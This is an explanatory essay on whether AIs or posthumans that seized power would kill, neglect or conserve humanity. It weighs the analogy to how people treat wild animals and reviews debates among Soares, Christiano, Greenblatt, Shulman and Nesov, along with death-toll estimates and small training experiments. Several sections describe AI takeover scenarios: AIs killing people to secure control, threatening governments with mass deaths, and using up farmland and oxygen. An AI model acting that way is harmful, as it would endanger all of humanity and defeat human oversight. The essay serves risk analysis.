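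The shelters would also have to supply air, water and spare parts. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, relying on a working civilisation outside. Unless an AI helped to maintain them, a few shelters would probably only delay extinction.

All of these dangers are much greater from agents that do not need a living planet. Genetically enhanced posthumans would still breathe air and eat food, so anything that made the Earth uninhabitable for baseline humans would probably kill them too. Uploads, like AIs, would run on computers and could do without crops or oxygen, though uploads would remember having needed them.

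### Losing income, influence and then food

People could also lose the resources they live on even if the climate stayed pleasant and no AI seized power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and participate. If AIs did these things instead, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens about as little as one funded by oil.

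The losses would reinforce one another. People with less income would have less influence over the law, and the law would then do less to protect their income. This could happen even if each company and government were only keeping up with its competitors and every AI were doing exactly what its owner asked.

Competition for land is one way this could become deadly. Solar developers in the United States often pay landowners several times the rent a farmer would. If AI companies could profitably outbid farmers everywhere, food would become more expensive just as most people's work lost its value. People who owned land or shares might do very well, but everyone else would depend on payments from governments that no longer needed them.

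In a 2021 story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined automated companies that increasingly produced goods for one another. By the time people realised that the companies were not working in their interest, the companies were too well defended and too involved in meeting basic needs for anyone to shut them down. They then used up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people needed and machines did not, though nobody in the story intended to kill anyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe other ways an event could kill all or almost all humans, which they call omnicide. They present these scenarios as possibilities that people can still avoid.

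The difference between "all" and "almost all" matters particularly for the slow route. If one person in 10,000 kept a farm that no company wanted, 800,000 people would be left, which is plenty to continue the species. Falling birth rates would also take a long time to cause extinction. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to dwindle to one. People who still had some power would have many chances to reverse such a decline, but Kulveit and his colleagues mainly worry that people would have lost that power permanently.

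This route fits genetically enhanced posthumans better than the physical routes do. These posthumans would also need farmland, and if they earned a thousand times as much as baseline humans, they could buy it all without making the planet less pleasant for themselves.

### What it would cost to spare everyone

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people.

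Most of what an AI would lose by sparing humans comes from delay. An AI with the technology to spread through space could eventually use billions of galaxies, but the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the part of the universe we could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay would then put about one part in 60 billion out of reach, which lies between Christiano's two figures. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humans will probably survive on a tiny share of what AIs control, uses an estimate of four billion reachable galaxies, which would make the loss a fifteenth of a galaxy.

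On these figures, humans in the AI's position would spare humanity if they cared even slightly. Christiano notes that a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, so one part in 60 billion is about $1,700. The world spent at least $124 billion on biodiversity in 2019, which is over 70 million times as much. An AI that gave up even a millionth of that share for humans would still meet the condition *v* > *c* by a factor of more than 70.

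People also spend much more than $1,700 a year on things most of them hardly care about. Christiano's examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods whose existence people doubt. He knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify confidence that it would care less than this.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He also describes a way to keep them physically alive using few resources. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably take less than a month.

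A reader of "Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline" asked whether an AI might find it more efficient to turn all life on Earth into computers. The reply was that a sufficiently stingy AI could even kill everyone and recreate humanity later from genetic data and old websites. That might preserve the species, but it would not save anyone now alive.

### Whether a little concern buys a little protection

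A reader of Greenblatt's essay thinks this reasoning confuses two kinds of slight concern. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth five cents, you always buy peaches rather than spend 1% of your fruit budget on apples.

Let *h* be the value an AI places on keeping humans alive, *g* the value it places on a galaxy, and *N* the number of galaxies it could reach. It would give up at most *h*/*g* galaxies for humans, so

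*v* = *h*/(*gN*)

while the cost of a month's delay is *c* = 1/(60 billion). With *N* at four billion, *v* is greater than *c* only if *h* is greater than about *g*/15. A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, so the AI would have to value humanity more than whatever it could do with about seven billion of them. Calling this a tiny percentage of the universe does not make it a small sacrifice for such an AI.

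Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, which leads some agents, however rich they become, to give up a small share of what they have to avoid harming beings that already exist. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI would not spare humans if it cared only about how matter ended up arranged. His critics replied that disregarding such enormous quantities is a human quirk that a superintelligence would probably lack, because the quirk would make it worse at achieving its goals.

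Greenblatt seems right that this kind of concern is possible, since many people have it. But humans are only one example, which is a poor basis for a confident forecast about AI. They are better evidence about uploads, which would start out with the same concern.

### When a month is expensive

The loss from a delay is as small as one part in 60 billion only if the AI doesn't mind waiting. Suppose it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, which would make it more patient than most investors. A month's delay would then lose it nearly a thousandth of the value, about 50 million times as much as before. If a year's wait halved the value of everything, a month's delay would lose it more than 5%. Greenblatt observes that impatient AIs would often be less dangerous in another way, because they would value a takeover less if its benefits came slowly and would be more willing to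 make deals.

Even a perfectly patient AI could also lose a lot by delaying if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month, and they will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one stops growing for a month to build shelters for humans, its rival becomes twice as large as it is. It then ends up with a third of everything instead of half, which is a third less than it would have had. Even a three-day pause would leave it with about 3.5% less. If the larger AI destroyed the smaller one instead of sharing with it, the AI that paused could lose everything.

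Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to pause together, since neither would then fall behind. But they would have to trust each other. One reader of Soares's post suggested that AIs might well divide the universe between them and leave humans out of the negotiations. Soares does not expect long struggles over resources. He thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly and would then have no rival to hurry it.

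### Guards for eight billion people

AIs that were only slightly stronger than humanity would have other reasons to kill people. Christiano thinks they might threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. They might also be unable to make sure that humans were harmless without killing them. Soares says it would be easier for stronger systems to take people apart than to watch them all closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

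Carl Shulman, who wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, disagreed about the resources needed to watch humans. In his replies to Soares, he argued that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with that human's body. A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide about 48 kilowatts for each person on Earth. Even if each guard used as much power as a human body, about 100 watts, ten guards per person would use only about 2% of that. Shulman added that the guards could also look after people's homes and machinery.

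This works only for an AI that already has a share of the Sun's output and reliable robots for policing, and it might have neither during a takeover. Another reader suggested that it could destroy human technology instead of humans, since people without computers could not build a superintelligence for a very long time. But most people now depend on that technology for food, so billions might die, though the species would probably survive.

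### Concern for the wrong thing

Christiano's remaining reason is that an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival. It could want a giant data centre specifically on Earth rather than anywhere else in the galaxy, or it might dislike people.

Soares and Yudkowsky think that even an AI with some apparently friendly preferences would probably not keep people alive and free. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could make far more symmetrical things out of the same atoms. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. The same problem affects xAI's plan to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, because people are unlikely to be the best possible source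 of either.

An AI could also care about people's wishes but misinterpret them badly. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky suppose that one of an AI's billion preferences is for "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget, until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. They offer these as examples rather than predictions because they doubt an AI would pick up such a preference at all.

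In his exchange with Christiano, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces us with an improved imitation. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

The symmetry argument is convincing against the hope that humans will be useful for some other goal, but less convincing against the possibility that an AI will care about whoever already exists. One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, or to improve them, but it would avoid trampling on them, much as people step round a stranger on the pavement whether or not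 the stranger is useful to them. It is still unknown whether training would produce such a habit, and whether the habit would survive as the AI became more powerful.

### Someone else might pay

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Shulman objected that Soares had left out this possibility and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond to its actions. If sparing humans takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, a small chance of a reward could be reason enough to do it.

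The buyers could be aliens who would like to meet us or would be sorry to hear that we had gone extinct. Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain patterns and sell them to aliens, but he says this is not what most people have in mind when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

Christiano also mentions a stranger kind of bargain, in which people who kept control of AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat humans kindly. A real AI that had taken over could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it might use a few of its resources to help humans just in case. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, because the parties never communicate and each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. Soares says one version of the argument has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever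 he has examined it closely.

Even if the AI took these bargains seriously, the best offer might be for something humans don't want. Another comment under Greenblatt's essay compares the argument to Pascal's wager with several gods, each demanding something different. Some aliens might offer the most for humans in suspended animation, and others for a zoo. A frozen copy would also suit the widest range of later trading partners, which could make it the AI's safest choice. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the best offer would be for something people consider as bad as death. He thinks much of the demand would come from beings who wanted to satisfy human wishes.

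### How many would die

Greenblatt has revised his estimates several times. All of them assume that AIs have already taken over.

| Estimate | Chance that most people die | Chance that over 99% or everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| First comment on Soares's post, 2023 | not given | 50% for over 99%, 33% for everyone |
| The same comment, as later edited | 40% | 20% for over 99% |
| Redwood Research essay, 2025 | not given as one figure | 25% for everyone |
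| Later comment on the essay | 35% from rapid industrial growth | 25% for something "effectively like extinction" |

The essay's 25% combines 15% for extinction through industrial growth, 5% for killing during a takeover and 4% for AIs that actively want people dead, with some rounding. On average, he expected about half of all people to die. In a later comment, he was more pessimistic about industrial growth. In the essay, he had put the chance that this growth would cause a high death toll at 25%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at 15%. He does not make clear whether the comment's new figure of 25% covers only industrial growth.

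The figures for industrial growth depend mostly on a guess about whether AIs would have any motive to keep humans alive. Greenblatt put the chance of at least a slight motive, from the AIs' own concern or from trade, at 85%, and the chance that it would be too weak at 15%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that people survive the growth, which he raised a little because some AIs might not want to grow fast. A reader of the essay thought the chance of such a motive was no more than 10% to 15%, which by the same method gives about a 90% chance that most people die. In the Redwood Research discussion, Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at 35%, and relied more on trade, which he thought had a 75% chance of providing the motive if AIs took it seriously.

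Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because very few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. He thinks an AI able to kill four billion people could probably kill the rest. The comparison is weaker for unintended deaths, since heat and hunger would reach some places years before others.

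Christiano's recent figures measure something different, because they include the chance that AIs take over in the first place. In September 2026 he put the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and wrote that "most people could die" if it happened. Two months later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. At a lecture in Toronto that month, he put the chance of being dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage within a year at "maybe 20 percent", according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. The 20% covers more than death, so it does not directly contradict the lower figures.

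In 2023 Christiano thought a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions. If he still thinks so, his three-year figure from September implies a chance of about 7% or 8% that billions of people die as a result of losing control by 2029. He describes his September numbers as his beliefs, not the output of a model, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

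Greenblatt and Christiano say the exact share of people who would die makes little difference to how seriously they take a takeover, since they would consider it a catastrophe even if everyone lived. Shulman thinks the number matters a great deal, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compares falsely claiming that death is nearly certain to a climate campaigner telling people that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

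## Where the wild-animal analogy holds and where it fails

Nobody can observe what a superintelligence does after a takeover, so estimates of how many people would die rest on guesses about its motives. Much of the wild-animal analogy's appeal is that it draws on outcomes people can observe. But writers use the analogy for three purposes, which need very different amounts of support.

Some writers use the analogy as an illustration. Hawking's flooded anthill and the dried-up lake in Romania show that a powerful agent can destroy weaker beings without wishing them harm. One clear case is enough to establish this, however little humans resemble ants or snails. But these examples show only that such disasters can happen, and they would show this even if the disasters were extremely rare.

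Others use the comparison as evidence for a prediction, as Sparrow does when he infers how posthumans would treat us from how people treat animals. The comparison supports such a prediction only if whatever caused the animals' fate is also present in the human case and humans have no protection that the animals lacked.

The comparison can also serve as a moral challenge rather than a prediction. If people may disregard an animal's welfare because it is less intelligent, they seem to have no complaint when a more intelligent being disregards theirs. beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals*, an excerpt from a Vox essay, notes that people who feel threatened by clever machines often say that feelings, not intelligence, make humans special, even though many other animals have feelings too. Anyone who gives this answer therefore has a reason to take animals more seriously.

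A better answer would name a difference between humans and animals that no superior being could cite against humans, such as Buchanan's threshold. People could also side with their own species, though AIs could then do the same. The outcome of this argument has little to do with anyone's safety. If an AI took the sunlight, even perfectly consistent vegans would starve, and an AI that happened to like people would leave them safe however inconsistent they were about animals. Whether humans will die out depends on whether the prediction is correct, and several differences between humans and wild animals might undermine it.

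### The people in the valley can speak

Unlike squirrels, the families can ask the dam engineers for more time. Grace thinks ants may lack not only language but also the concepts for a deal, and the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Humans have all of these. She doubts that agreements would become impossible just because an AI had thoughts far beyond ours, since "go over there and we won't kill you" needs only simple ideas.

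Humans may not need to think very flexibly to make useful agreements with an AI, just as a sheepdog works well with a shepherd without understanding the price of wool. This is a possible answer to the objection that ants fail to communicate because they cannot think flexibly enough, and that humans might fall short with an AI in the same way.

The history of dams gives some idea of how much speech protects people. The World Commission on Dams estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. Many of them received poor land or no compensation, but hardly any drowned when the reservoirs filled, because they could understand a warning and had somewhere else to go. Objecting was sometimes more dangerous than leaving. In 1982 Guatemalan soldiers and militiamen deliberately killed several hundred Maya Achi people from Río Negro, a village that had refused to make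 way for the Chixoy dam. Speech therefore seems to protect people well against accidents, but much less against an agent that wants the whole valley and will not accept a refusal.

### Humans make the AIs

Wild animals could not influence what people want, but developers choose how to train an AI, so they can try to make it care about humans in a way that people never cared about voles. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, though training an AI does not guarantee that it will turn out as its developers intended.

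An AI can lose a value even when nobody means to remove it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a small language model already trained to be more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on helpful answers to everyday tasks, such as summarising and brainstorming, and another on computer code. On 30 questions about the treatment of animals, the original model scored 60%, the copy trained on code 65%, and the copy trained on helpful answers 36%. Another language model did the scoring, and much larger models may behave differently. Still, a developer who did not test for a value could easily remove it this way without noticing.

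Our treatment of animals shows how beings with human motives treat the weak, so it is better evidence about uploads and enhanced people, whose motives come from humans, than about AIs. Robin Hanson, however, thinks that machine minds smarter than us may well keep many human values, at least for an important period (*On Homo Deus*, Overcoming Bias). Such minds might treat us roughly as people treat wildlife, protecting some in reserves and flooding the habitat of others to build reservoirs. An AI with very different motives might treat humans much better or much worse than that, and we could not learn which by studying how people treat wildlife.

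### Humans may be above the threshold

If Buchanan is right that everyone above a threshold of practical reason has the same moral status, humans differ from wild animals in the most important respect, because humans are above that threshold. A posthuman who agreed with him would think that humans have the same moral status as posthumans.

This protects humans only from agents that accept the threshold, place humans above it and act accordingly. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the native peoples of the Americas were truly human and that nobody was allowed to enslave them or take their property, but Spanish colonists kept forcing many of them to work. The colonists were exploiting them for their labour, not indifferent to them, but the case shows how little can change when a respected authority recognises someone as a person. An AI that gave human welfare no weight would have even less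 reason to change its behaviour, whether or not the threshold was real.

### Richer and better-informed agents

People often lose species that they would have liked to keep. They may not know how their activities affect a species, and those who do know may fail to coordinate. Farmers who can barely feed their families can't easily afford to lose goats to leopards. A rich, well-informed and well-organised agent would have fewer of these problems.

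Ignorance of a species' existence is the difficulty least likely to carry over from wild animals to humans. Hardly anyone had heard of Parreys' thermal snail before it disappeared from its lake, but humans number eight billion, live almost everywhere on land, and wrote most of what today's AIs learn from. A large enough project could still make the whole Earth as vulnerable as that one lake, but the agent in charge would know that humans lived there.

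The effects of wealth are more mixed. Europe had at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, about 58% more than a decade earlier, although wolves kill livestock and people once exterminated them across much of the continent. But richer people consume more. Manfred Lenzen and colleagues estimated in 2012 that 30% of the threats to species were due to international trade, much of it in goods such as coffee and timber for rich countries. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on farm animal welfare, observes that people already have enough wealth to end factory farming many times over but choose not to. People want something from chickens, whereas an AI might want nothing from humans. Even so, an agent can evidently have enough wealth to be kind and still not be kind for a long time.

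### Depending on someone else's systems

Most voles would do fine if every human vanished, but most people could not live for long without farms, pumps and power stations, and AIs or posthumans may eventually run all of these. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Harari imagines people relying so heavily on an all-knowing network that "Disconnection will mean death."

If posthumans rebuilt the economy so that baseline humans could no longer feed themselves, those humans would be more like horses in a stable than voles in a meadow. On Palmer's view, people who make animals dependent owe them care, so the posthumans might owe these humans food. The argument is weaker for AIs if humans built the systems and, unlike the horses, chose to rely on them, because the AIs would not have created the dependence.

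Dependence also makes people vulnerable in a way that wild animals are not. Factories that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser help to feed roughly half of humanity. If an AI ran these factories and diverted their natural gas to a use it preferred, billions of people could starve even if nobody touched their land, water or sunlight. An agent that recognised a duty to its dependants would keep the factories running. If it recognised no such duty, people would be safer if they could still grow enough food without its help.

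### Neanderthals

Neanderthals may be a closer match for humans than any wild animal. They made tools and jewellery, probably had some form of speech, and ate much the same food as the modern humans who spread into Europe. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals* dates their effective extinction to 34,000 years ago. Modern humans could have caused it directly through violence, or indirectly through disease or competition for resources.

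Neanderthals may have died out because another human species, modern humans, took what they needed, but many researchers doubt that this competition was the cause. Leiden University (2021) reported that most experts in a survey thought the main cause was demographic. Neanderthals lived in smaller groups, so inbreeding may have weakened them. Dusseldorp, one of the researchers, urged colleagues to stop treating competition as the standard explanation. Heidelberg Academy of Sciences' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* describes genetic evidence consistent with a demographic cause. Late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus were very similar genetically, and their numbers collapsed between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago, while modern humans were spreading across Europe.

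Burke and colleagues conclude in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (2026) that the cause of Neanderthal extinction may also have varied from place to place. According to ScienceAlert, they think modern humans may have played a more active part in western Europe, where the two species' core regions overlapped. Neanderthal groups in the Balkans and southern Italy were far apart and may have died out mainly because they were isolated.

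Neanderthals may also have merged with the newcomers. Mind Matters (2025) quotes the abstract of a mathematical model in which small but repeated arrivals of modern humans replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if the newcomers have no advantage. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. If newcomers make up a fraction *m* of a group's parents in every generation, then after *t* generations the original population's share of the group's ancestry is

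(1 − *m*)ᵗ

If a population lost 0.5% of its remaining original ancestry each generation (*m* = 0.5%), less than 1% would be left after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. Discover's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery* suggests calling this absorption instead of extinction, since most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

Genetically enhanced posthumans could absorb baseline humans in the same way, through generations of intermarriage, as long as the two groups could still have children together. This could happen without either group being indifferent to the other, and it would fit Harari's forecast that *Homo sapiens* will upgrade itself step by step rather than die in a robot revolt. AIs cannot have children with humans, so the Neanderthals' absorption is poor evidence about them. Neanderthals also probably never numbered more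 than tens of thousands at any time, which left them vulnerable to inbreeding and a few harsh winters in a way that a species of eight billion is not.

### What base rates can show

A forecaster can ask how often something happened across a class of similar cases, rather than look for one perfect match. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates what share of other species dies out when a much more capable one appears. The estimates range from zero to 67%, depending on the animals and places counted. Their weighted average is 6.7%, and their geometric mean is 0.5%.

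Very small numbers pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, the ordinary average of 67% and 0.01% is about 34%, but their geometric mean is about 0.8%. The choice of average therefore changes Freitas-Groff's result more than tenfold, and neither choice is obviously right.

He also considered other classes, such as past inventions that people had feared and natural threats like asteroids. Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. The averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control were much higher, at 16% to 26%. He offers these figures as rough starting points for people to adjust. They resemble the record for wildlife, in which far more species have lost most of their land than have gone extinct.

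However, most of the figures for species come from a single example, humans. Humans have probably caused thousands of extinctions, but these are weak evidence of how other capable beings would behave. The figures also mix different causes. Humans probably hunted many of the large animals that vanished after people reached Australia and the Americas, and leaving out such cases would lower the estimated rate of extinction through indifference. Including species that still exist but are already doomed would raise it.

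Humans are not an average species either. Large animals that breed slowly, like humans, have been particularly likely to die out. But humans are widespread and can live on almost anything, which usually helps a species survive. Nobody can tell from the animal record which of these features would matter more in a world run by AIs.

### Whether AIs would conserve humans

Some people find the analogy hopeful. Humans set up reserves and breed rare animals in zoos, so AIs might look after humans in the same way, and be much better at it.

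If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* calls it wishful thinking to hope that an AI would preserve us as people preserve nature, mainly because an AI would probably develop strange desires of its own and would have no particular reason to share the human fondness for nature. Even an AI that did share it might not be good for us, because people conserve selectively. The giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice, and many people would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With better technology, people might also alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, so that the larvae numbed their victims first or lived in plants instead.

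AIs might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed new humans who never felt lonely, or who had no music. If AIs objected to cruelty, as people do when they think about screwworms, they would have a reason to change humans, who run factory farms. The new humans might be perfectly content, but baseline humans would be extinct.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) suggests a more practical motive for conservation. A superintelligence might protect older species in case they had qualities it could not reproduce, such as the experience of having a living body. This might save the human species, but the superintelligence would probably need to keep only a small number of humans.

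Vladimir Nesov is more optimistic about survival in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that when people care about preserving species, the ones still heading for extinction are those that are expensive to save, whereas a superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage could save humans using very few of its resources. He compares humans to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people probably wouldn't want to die out if they could protect it with trivial effort and no danger to themselves. An AI trained on human writing might acquire at least that much concern for humans, and Nesov accepts that his argument fails if it does not.

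Humans in Nesov's future could live very well, but they would have no power. AIs would keep nearly all the galaxies, and no human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as theirs, because that would take too much matter. A reader objected that this outcome requires AIs to value humans within a narrow range, since AIs that valued them slightly less would let them die, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But the range is enormous if sparing humans takes about one part in 60 billion of the AIs' resources. An AI willing to give up anything from that amount to one part in a hundred, a share 600 million times larger, would keep humans alive and still hold nearly everything. Nesov's argument faces a more serious problem if AIs do not care about humans at all, or care only about some feature of them.

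Another reader worried about who would decide what to preserve. Jeff Bezos paid for an expedition that raised Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor, and they went to the Smithsonian. This was generous, but nobody else could choose what he rescued.

### How a species can survive while its members suffer

Conservation mostly aims to preserve species and ecosystems, and individual animals can do badly under it. In the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve near Amsterdam, managers let herds of deer, horses and cattle live with very little human help. Food ran short in the winter of 2017–18, and more than half of roughly 5,200 animals died, most of them shot by rangers before they could starve. Protesters threw hay over the fence. None of the species was in danger. An AI with similar principles might let humans go through famines and epidemics because it thought this was their natural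 way of life.

Closer management can be just as hard on individuals. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had enough giraffes with similar genes. An AI that wanted only to preserve the human species could manage a few thousand people the same way, deciding who may have children and who is surplus.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, warned that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and asked readers to consider the different ways people relate to animals. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components of much larger ones, some of them so devoted to a single task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. Nesov does not expect this. He thinks farmed animals suffer because people get something useful from them, and that a mature superintelligence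 would have no use for humans. Both could be right, since an AI might have no use for people who need food and sleep but plenty of use for humanlike software. Uploaded minds could therefore be in more danger of exploitation than biological humans.

### Whether kindness to animals would protect humans

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought it was a wonderful idea, but most of his friends did not believe it because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Squirrels cannot repay humans for treating them well, and it is not obvious why a superintelligence would do so on their behalf.

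Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might expect a more capable AI to overtake it one day, and might treat humans well in the hope that its successor would do the same for it. He calls this principle "recurprocity" and has high confidence in it, though he acknowledges having no empirical evidence for any of his principles. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs before humans' needs. Recurprocity also depends on the successor learning from the example, and an AI that could shape its successor's values would do better to make the successor loyal directly.

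People who want to teach AIs by example face the same difficulty. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* lists how humanity lives with nature among the factors that will determine how a superintelligence treats us. But if developers could choose an AI's values precisely, they could make it care about humans regardless of how people treat animals. If they had no influence over its values, a good example would not help either. Example might matter when AIs learn much of their morality from human writing and developers can only partly correct it, which is roughly the situation today.

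*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) provides some evidence that concern for animals can extend to humans. The researchers trained one small model on artificial documents about animal welfare that never mentioned human welfare, and another on documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents scored higher for compassion towards humans on a 15-question test, and the difference remained after further ordinary training. This is encouraging, although they used only one kind of small model and made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In another experiment, training on documents about animals at first made a model much more compassionate towards animals than training on example conversations did, but this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

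Producing those documents didn't require anyone to treat chickens better, so the experiment supports changing what AIs are trained on more than changing how people behave. Better treatment of animals might eventually change what people write, but a developer could add such documents to an AI's training data much sooner.

Making an AI less biased against animals could also remove a reason for it to favour humans. In the tests where Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models weighed mental capacity instead of species, human participants always favoured the human over a chimpanzee, even when the chimpanzee had greater mental capacity. The questions drew attention to mental capacity, which may have influenced the models' answers. An AI with the participants' bias would be safer for humans, although it would treat chimpanzees unfairly.

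How an AI learns to treat weaker beings may therefore matter more than what it learns about particular species. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes judging advanced systems partly by how they reason about unequal power, using relations between people and animals as the model. An AI that spared animals because they were already there and could not defend themselves would have the same reason to spare humans.
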